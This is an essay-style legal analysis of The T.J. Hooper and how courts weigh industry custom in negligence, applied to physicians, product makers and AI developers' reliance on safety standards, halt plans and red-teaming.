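The distinction between customers and strangers fits *The T.J. Hooper* badly. The barge company had hired the tugs, so if contracting parties can be trusted to bargain for the right precautions, Hand should have deferred to the towing trade. But these parties may not have been able to bargain well. To pay extra for a radio, a barge owner would have had to know which tugs had a working one, and here even the tug owner did not keep track. The coal owners had contracted with the barge company, not with the tugs. Bargaining also takes time to work. Customers who have dealt with a risk for decades have probably pushed prices and precautions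 to a sensible level, but they may not yet know what a new device is worth to them. The bargaining argument is therefore weakest for the "new and available devices" Hand was writing about.

Solomon defends custom on grounds that do not depend on contracts. He argues that a negligence verdict declares the defendant's conduct wrongful, which is unfair to someone who did what everyone in the trade accepted. If a trade ought to do better, he thinks legislatures and agencies should say so, because they are better placed than a judge or jury to decide that. He would presume custom correct for both sides and let either side rebut the presumption. He accepts that *The T.J. Hooper* would then come out the other way.

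Legislatures, however, may not act, or may act badly. Congress had considered radio at sea but did not require it on small tugs. Solomon cites Justice Stevens's point that the *Titanic* complied with British lifeboat rules, though its boats had places for only about half the people aboard. He answers that giving legal rules more force in court would draw more public attention to the bad ones. That might eventually improve the rules, but it would not help the people injured in the meantime.

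Scholars also disagree about how much custom matters to juries now. Kenneth Abraham, another tort scholar, worries about "unbounded" negligence cases, in which jurors lack the guidance that an existing norm, such as a custom or statute, gives them in "bounded" cases. Solomon replies that he sees no reason to believe juries follow custom even when they hear about it, and that Abraham cites no evidence that they do.

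Gideon Parchomovsky and Alex Stein, in *Torts and Innovation* (2008), assume that custom matters a good deal and object to its effect on new technology. After an accident, a firm that used the conventional method can cite custom in its defense. A firm that tried something new lacks that defense, even if its method is safer on average, and a court may count the departure from custom against it. In their view, courts therefore penalize innovators and favor firms that copy. The *T.J. Hooper* rule reduces the advantage of copying, because a firm that follows custom may still lose. It does less to reduce the penalty for innovating, since section 13 makes any departure from custom evidence of negligence. Pennsylvania had dealt with that problem in *Cunningham* by requiring claimants to show that an unusual method was also more dangerous.

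### Physicians

Medicine is the largest exception to the rule. In ordinary injury cases, Peters (2024) writes, a defendant's compliance with custom is "relevant but not binding". In malpractice cases, courts have traditionally defined due care by what the profession customarily does, so a physician who proves compliance has a complete defense. The usual justification is that jurors cannot judge medical technique without adopting its practitioners' standards. Hurwitz and Lu add that the professional standard mostly applies to self-regulating professions, whose members also answer to licensing authorities. Posner's reasoning should also favor deference to medical custom because patients are customers, although few of them know enough to bargain over which tests they receive.

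The Supreme Court of Washington refused to defer to professional custom in *Helling v. Carey* (1974). Barbara Helling had been seeing two ophthalmologists since 1959. They first measured the pressure in her eyes in 1968, when she was thirty-two, and found glaucoma that had already destroyed her peripheral vision. Experts for both sides agreed that the profession did not routinely test patients under forty, because only about one in 25,000 of them had the disease. The jury found for the doctors, but the court quoted Holmes and Hand and held the doctors negligent as a matter of law. It reasoned that the test was simple, cheap and harmless, and that the one patient in 25,000 deserved the same protection as older patients.

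The court did not do the arithmetic. At one case in 25,000, testing everyone is worthwhile only if finding a case saves more than 25,000 times the price of a test. At a hypothetical price of $2 per test, each case found would have to save more than $50,000. A 32-year-old woman's sight may well be worth more than that. But that threshold holds only if one test catches every case, treatment then works, and no healthy patient pays for further examinations after a false alarm. Hand had better evidence for the radio, because the masters who received the forecasts had taken their tows to shelter.

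Washington's legislature responded to *Helling* in 1975 with a statute meant to restore the professional standard. In *Gates v. Jensen* (1979), the state's Supreme Court held that the statute, as worded, did not overturn *Helling*. Courts in other states mostly declined to follow *Helling*.

Fifty years later, the American Law Institute moved partway toward it. Its 2024 Restatement on medical malpractice replaces customary care with what Peters, who advised the drafters, calls "competent" care. In *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice*, Aaron, Robertson, King and colleagues (2025) explain that the new definition still draws on prevailing practice, since competence depends on what similar clinicians regard as competent in comparable circumstances. But it sometimes allows juries to override a customary practice that falls short of contemporary standards. Each state must decide whether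 to adopt the change, and in most states professional custom is still important and often decisive.

### Boats and scaffolds

Outside medicine, some courts have kept the rule but asked for more proof before faulting a whole trade. In *Sullivan v. Young Brothers* (1996), a suit involving a boatbuilder, the First Circuit cited Hand in saying that a court should not find, without good reason, that all boatbuilders had "unduly lagged." This is consistent with Hand's approach, since he judged the radio on its merits before he turned to custom. But it rules out the argument, which readers might draw from his more famous sentences, that an industry's custom deserves no weight because industries sometimes lag.

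Pennsylvania has gone further than Hand in restricting the use of industry custom, at least for defective products. A manufacturer is strictly liable for a defective product, meaning that it must pay for the harm even if it took due care. In *Sullivan v. Werner* (2023), a carpenter who fell through the platform of a mobile scaffold claimed that its design was defective. The trial judge excluded the manufacturer's evidence that the scaffold met industry and government safety standards, and the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania upheld the exclusion. The lead opinion reasoned that the jury had to judge the scaffold, and that evidence of compliance would draw its attention to how carefully the manufacturer had behaved.

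The court had once made ordinary usage the "unbending test" of negligence, but it now kept evidence of industry standards from the jury altogether, much as Maine's court had done with the mine owners' custom in *Mayhew*. The exclusion applies only to strict liability. If the carpenter had sued for negligence, the manufacturer's care would have been the issue and the jury could have heard about the standards. Hurwitz and Lu observe that states also differ on whether to exclude such evidence. In *Kim v. Toyota* (2018), a strict liability case about a pickup truck without electronic stability control as standard equipment, the Supreme Court of California allowed evidence of industry custom. It held that such evidence may help a jury weigh a design's safety against its cost, but that a manufacturer may not use it simply to show that it did what its competitors did.

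## The rule and AI developers' appeals to industry standards

Many AI companies want formal safety standards, and Hurwitz and Lu suspect they want them partly for protection against civil suits. A company that was sued would argue that it took due care because it tested and safeguarded its system as its competitors did, or because it followed a published framework. The tug owner made much the same argument in 1932. AI developers have a better excuse, because nobody yet knows as much about making an AI system safe as tug owners knew about radio.

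### The case for following the industry

The argument is strongest for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. The best-known American framework, the AI Risk Management Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is voluntary. Choi (2024) notes in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* that NIST leaves the choice of metrics and thresholds to "human judgment" and concedes a "current lack of consensus on robust and verifiable measurement methods". It seems unfair to call a company careless for failing to meet a standard that nobody had set. According to Hurwitz and Lu, defendants accused of negligently omitting a safeguard already answer that no accepted standard requires it.

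Anthropic, a frontier developer, made a similar argument outside court. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, quotes a letter about a proposed AI safety law in which the company told California lawmakers that AI safety is "a nascent field where best practices are the subject of original ...". Anthropic accepted that a developer should share liability for a catastrophe if its safety protocol fell short of "best practices or relevant standards" and the shortfall materially contributed to the harm. Weil objects that in a field with unsolved problems, the best known practices may still be inadequate.

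Hindsight is another worry, because a missing safeguard looks obvious after an accident, and a company that keeps updating its model may well have added it before trial. Courts can guard against this to some extent. In *Fillingane v. Siemens* (2002), Mississippi's highest court held that an engineering standard published in 1975 could not by itself prove what the industry knew in 1974. But in *Sappington v. Skyjack* (2008), a federal appeals court let a claimant use a later standard to show that a safer design had been feasible. Hand was less careful about dates when he used the 1932 price of a radio to judge a 1928 voyage.

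Choi suggests that customary care, the traditional test for physicians, may suit AI better than reasonable care. Practices are changing fast and experts disagree, so a court might choose badly if it had to pick one approach as reasonable. Under a customary test, a developer could meet the standard by following any recognized school of thought. Experts would still have to testify in public about the custom, and courts could still punish obviously unacceptable practices.

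Hurwitz and Lu point out, however, that AI engineers have no licensing boards like those of physicians, and expect judges to be less willing to defer to them. Only a handful of companies make up the frontier, so each company's choices are a large part of the custom it would later cite. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, warn that one company's irresponsible practices may weaken the others' incentives to be careful. If custom settled due care, a company that relaxed its safeguards would also help lower the legal standard for its rivals. Many of the people at risk, such as the victims of a cyberattack, would be strangers who never agreed to the companies' practices.

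### The tug case as a reply

In *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues argue that many AI companies may already be in breach of their duty of care. A 2024 NIST supplement on generative AI suggests that organizations "devise a plan to halt development or deployment" of a system that poses unacceptable risk. In voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023, leading companies had said they would work on shared safety standards, such as the NIST framework. Kierans and colleagues conclude that a halt plan is part of the accepted standard of practice. They cite a 2024 review suggesting that many frontier labs had no such plan, and they use the 1932 decision, without naming it, to argue that a shared omission is no excuse.

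The rule stops a company from using industry custom as an excuse, but it does not show that due care requires a halt plan. NIST tells organizations to apply its framework "as best suits their needs", so one suggested action in a supplement is weak evidence that every careful company must take it. Hand had findings about how a radio helped a tow, whereas Kierans and colleagues infer from NIST's "even-handed reputation" and its consultation of stakeholders that its practices are reasonable. They also write that a company without a plan would be liable for any damages that follow from the omission, but a claimant would first have to prove that a plan would have prevented the harm.

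Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, compare the radio to the warnings that AI systems produce about themselves, such as risk scores and logs of possible policy violations. They argue that a developer with such warnings has a duty to act on them, whatever its competitors do. In their view, a developer that ignores its warnings is in a weaker position than the tug owner, who had failed to acquire the means to receive warnings.

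The comparison with T.J. Hooper works well if the logs clearly identified the danger that later caused the harm, but less well if they flag thousands of harmless conversations for every dangerous one. The tug masters needed to hear only two forecasts a day and could respond by waiting in a nearby harbor. A claimant relying on logs would need to show how often the warnings were right and what the company could have done about them. Mukherjee and Chang accept that documented adherence to the NIST framework could be "powerful evidence" for a developer but, citing Hand, say it would not be conclusive.

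### Standards in 107 technology cases

Hurwitz and Lu studied how courts have treated such evidence in disputes over other technologies. They searched Westlaw, a legal database, for phrases such as "industry standard" near "liability", and for the names of standards bodies alongside terms from product liability law. They then read the results and found 107 cases that discussed standards substantively.

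They found that compliance with a standard is "almost never conclusive" and that noncompliance is "rarely sufficient by itself". In *Saunders v. Consumers Energy* (2022), a federal court treated a private electrical safety code as "mere evidence" of due care and gave more weight to the company's breach of a government permit condition. Who wrote a standard can also matter. In *Fayerweather v. Menard* (2003), a Wisconsin court noted concerns about whether the committee behind a voluntary standard represented a broad cross-section. People suing AI developers could raise the same concern about best practices from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported group.

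Compliance helps defendants more against punitive damages, which punish especially bad conduct, because it suggests that they did not consciously disregard a danger. This fits the more modest claim in *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) that following a future NIST standard, along with ethics guides and professional advice, could rebut a charge of recklessness. The paper adds that the accepted practice must still stand up to "logical scrutiny".

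Hurwitz and Lu predict that courts are unlikely to treat AI standards as safe harbors, at least in the near term. These standards have arrived before much of the experience that gives a custom its weight. Hurwitz and Lu expect litigants to use them mainly to support expert witnesses, to show that a safeguard was feasible, and to check what a company said about its own product. They allow that courts may be tempted to accept a widely recognized framework as good enough, since jurors would otherwise have very little guidance.

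The authors warn that their sample is not comprehensive, mixes jurisdictions and legal theories, and is too small for econometric analysis. They also disclose that ChatGPT drafted the survey and the AI discussion from their outlines and case summaries, and that they then revised the drafts. Some errors remain, including a footnote that combines the names of two separate cases, *Estate of Hicks v. Dana* and *Church Insurance v. Trippe*, into one. The main finding does not depend on such details, and it agrees with the Restatements.

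A more serious limit is that the sample contains only disputes that produced a reported decision. If lawyers turn away claimants because the defendant followed the usual practice, those disputes are missing from the sample. The survey is therefore a good source on what courts allow juries to consider, but it provides little evidence of how often a company that met industry standards ends up paying.

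### How narrow the inquiry is in practice

Weil thinks such a company will rarely have to pay damages. Before OpenAI released GPT-5, he predicted that if the company did "all the standard fine-tuning, red-teaming and evaluations", a court would be unlikely to hold it liable when someone jailbroke the model and ran a massive internet scam. (Red-teaming means attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses, and jailbreaking means tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards.) He thought this would probably be true even if the engineers knew the safeguards were likely to fail.

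Weil argues that courts ask narrow questions about breach. After a road accident, a court asks whether the driver was speeding or texting, not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether the driver needed such a large vehicle. He expects courts to treat AI developers the same way, examining particular safety measures rather than the decision to train and release a poorly understood system. He would therefore make developers strictly liable, however careful they were.

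Weil's view and Hurwitz and Lu's view can both be right. *The T.J. Hooper* lets a claimant argue that a whole industry takes too little care, but she still has to name a precaution and prove that it would have helped. Hand considered whether the tugs should have carried radios, not whether anyone should tow coal up the Atlantic coast in March. In a technical case, the claimant also needs an expert. Hurwitz and Lu cite *Howard v. Omni Hotels* (2012), in which a California court ruled for the defendant without a trial because the claimant's expert offered only a personal opinion that higher standards were warranted. An expert's opinion is much stronger if it rests on a published standard or a competitor's practice.

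Industry practice may therefore help claimants more than it helps AI developers. Van der Merwe and colleagues write that courts generally treat a failure to follow safety standards and best practices as strong evidence of negligence. Developers are most exposed when they omit precautions their rivals take, so the rule in *The T.J. Hooper* matters most when the whole industry omits the same precaution.

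### Which precautions resemble the radio

The radio was an easy case because it was cheap, it worked, other tugs had it, and one master admitted that he would have taken shelter if he had heard the forecast.

Some AI precautions closely resemble the radios in The T.J. Hooper. Hurwitz and Lu list age checks, monitoring, channels for reporting problems, and procedures for responding when a user is in danger. They imagine a company that followed a risk-management framework but never planned for talk of self-harm on a companion app for young people. A court could judge that omission without resolving any research question. Causation would be harder to prove, since in a suicide case the user cannot testify that a warning would have made a difference. But if the missing safeguard was an alert to a parent, the parent could testify that they would have acted on it, much as the tug master did about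 the weather reports.

Other demands go well beyond "new and available devices". No available method guarantees that a model will behave as intended. Red-teaming is available, and Mukherjee and Chang think that a failure to do it would be strong evidence of breach. But they also cite research in which extensively red-teamed models remained open to jailbreaks. A claimant can reasonably argue that a company should have tested its model or fixed a simple weakness that testing revealed, but not that testing should have made the model impossible to misuse. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* would similarly let developers blame the user only for sophisticated jailbreaks.

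Waiting is a precaution that needs no new technology. Weil argues that when the best safeguards are inadequate, it may be responsible to hold a model back until they improve. The tug case offers some support, because the radio was useful only to a master who was willing to stop. But a tug that stopped faced a short delay in harbor, while a developer that delays a release may lose its lead and deprive users of a useful product. A court that weighed those effects would be asking the kind of broad question that Weil expects courts to avoid.

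The halt plan falls between these examples. Suppose a claimant asked a court to apply Hand's remark that "some had them, some did not" to halt plans as they stood in 2024. If many labs had no plan and others did, the labs without one could not rely on a settled custom. The court would still have to ask whether the plans were worth having. A plan costs little to write but a great deal to carry out, and it is useful only if the company's tests can detect an unacceptable risk. The court would also have to decide what counts as having a plan. A document that set no thresholds and gave no one authority to stop the work would resemble the *Hooper*'s radio, which was on board but "practically useless". The best evidence on causation might be that a rival with similar test results held its model back, as the four other tugs put into the Breakwater.

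### The incentive not to look

In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Yale law professor Ramakrishnan defends using negligence law for foundation models, the general-purpose models on which many AI products run. He prefers negligence to strict liability and other alternatives partly because it is flexible enough for a technology with so many uses and because it takes more account of benefits that a developer creates for others but cannot charge for.

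He would change the law in two ways. First, courts would let people recover for some economic and emotional injuries when a model behaves much as a human wrongdoer would. Second, under a "malfunction doctrine", a claimant could reach the jury without further evidence of breach if a model did something closely analogous to a crime or an intentional tort, or clearly failed to meet legitimate expectations of safety. This doctrine would ease the difficulty Weil describes, because a claimant would no longer have to identify the missing precaution before trial. A developer could still tell the jury that it had followed industry practice.

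Ramakrishnan also argues that the threat of lawsuits discourages developers from investigating and disclosing new risks, although society relies heavily on them to find those risks. In Ramakrishnan's view, no change in liability rules can adequately fix this problem. The duty to act on safety logs that Mukherjee and Chang propose could make it worse by giving companies a reason to keep fewer logs. Ambitious safety policies carry a similar risk because, as Hurwitz and Lu note, a company's departure from its own safety practice can be evidence of negligence.

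The tug owner in *The T.J. Hooper* lost for failing to provide radios that would have let the crews learn about a danger. A court could likewise hold a developer negligent for not running a cheap, informative test. But the weather forecasts were public, so everyone could see what the tugs had missed. When only the developer can discover a risk, a claimant may never learn that it existed. Ramakrishnan concludes that government bodies or credibly neutral experts need the power to check developers' work before harm occurs.

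### Lawsuits and safe harbors

Early lawsuits have revealed little about how courts will treat AI industry standards. In May 2025 a federal court in Florida let the main claims proceed in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a wrongful death suit about a minor's relationship with an AI companion. The court declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as categorically protected speech. Mukherjee and Chang emphasize that it focused on the product's design, including the lack of age verification. But a ruling that lets a case proceed does not decide what due care required. Reports in January 2026 described settlements in *Garcia* and related suits, on undisclosed terms. Claimants also sued OpenAI over ChatGPT in two California cases in 2025, *Raine v. OpenAI* and *Shamblin v. OpenAI*. Hurwitz and Lu expect early settlements to slow the development of precedent.

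*Benavides v. Tesla* (2025), a case about driver-assistance software, came closer to the issue. Tesla wanted to cite an engineering society's scale of driving automation to show that drivers had to supervise its system constantly. The claimants tried to exclude the scale as prejudicial, but the judge allowed it. The jury still ordered Tesla to pay more than $240 million. The scale classifies systems but does not set safety requirements, so the case is only a loose parallel to a developer's claim that it met a safety standard.

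Legislatures can give compliance more weight than courts do. A safe harbor is a statute that protects defendants who meet a stated standard, or presumes that those defendants took due care. Hurwitz and Lu describe strong and weak versions from outside AI. Under the Michigan statute in *Taylor v. SmithKline Beecham* (2003), a manufacturer was not liable for a drug that federal regulators had approved, with specified exceptions. Texas law instead gives carmakers a presumption if they meet federal safety standards. In *Toyota v. Reavis* (2021), a Texas appeals court allowed a claimant to rebut that presumption with evidence that a standard was inadequate to protect the public. Under such a presumption, a claimant can still argue Hand's point that a whole industry may lag, but has to prove it.

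Van der Merwe and colleagues write that, without such a statute, complying with regulations is usually necessary but not sufficient to avoid liability. They accept that legislatures may choose to protect developers who comply, but urge caution because regulations can fall behind a fast-moving technology and companies can influence the regulators who write them.

Article 40 of the EU AI Act presumes that a high-risk AI system or general-purpose model meets the Act's requirements if it conforms to officially recognized European standards, but only for the requirements those standards cover. Hurwitz and Lu stress that this is not a rule about civil liability, and that its effect on a claim for damages depends on each member state's law. The EU considered a separate AI Liability Directive, which would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and presume a lack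 of due care if they refused. It abandoned the proposal in 2025.
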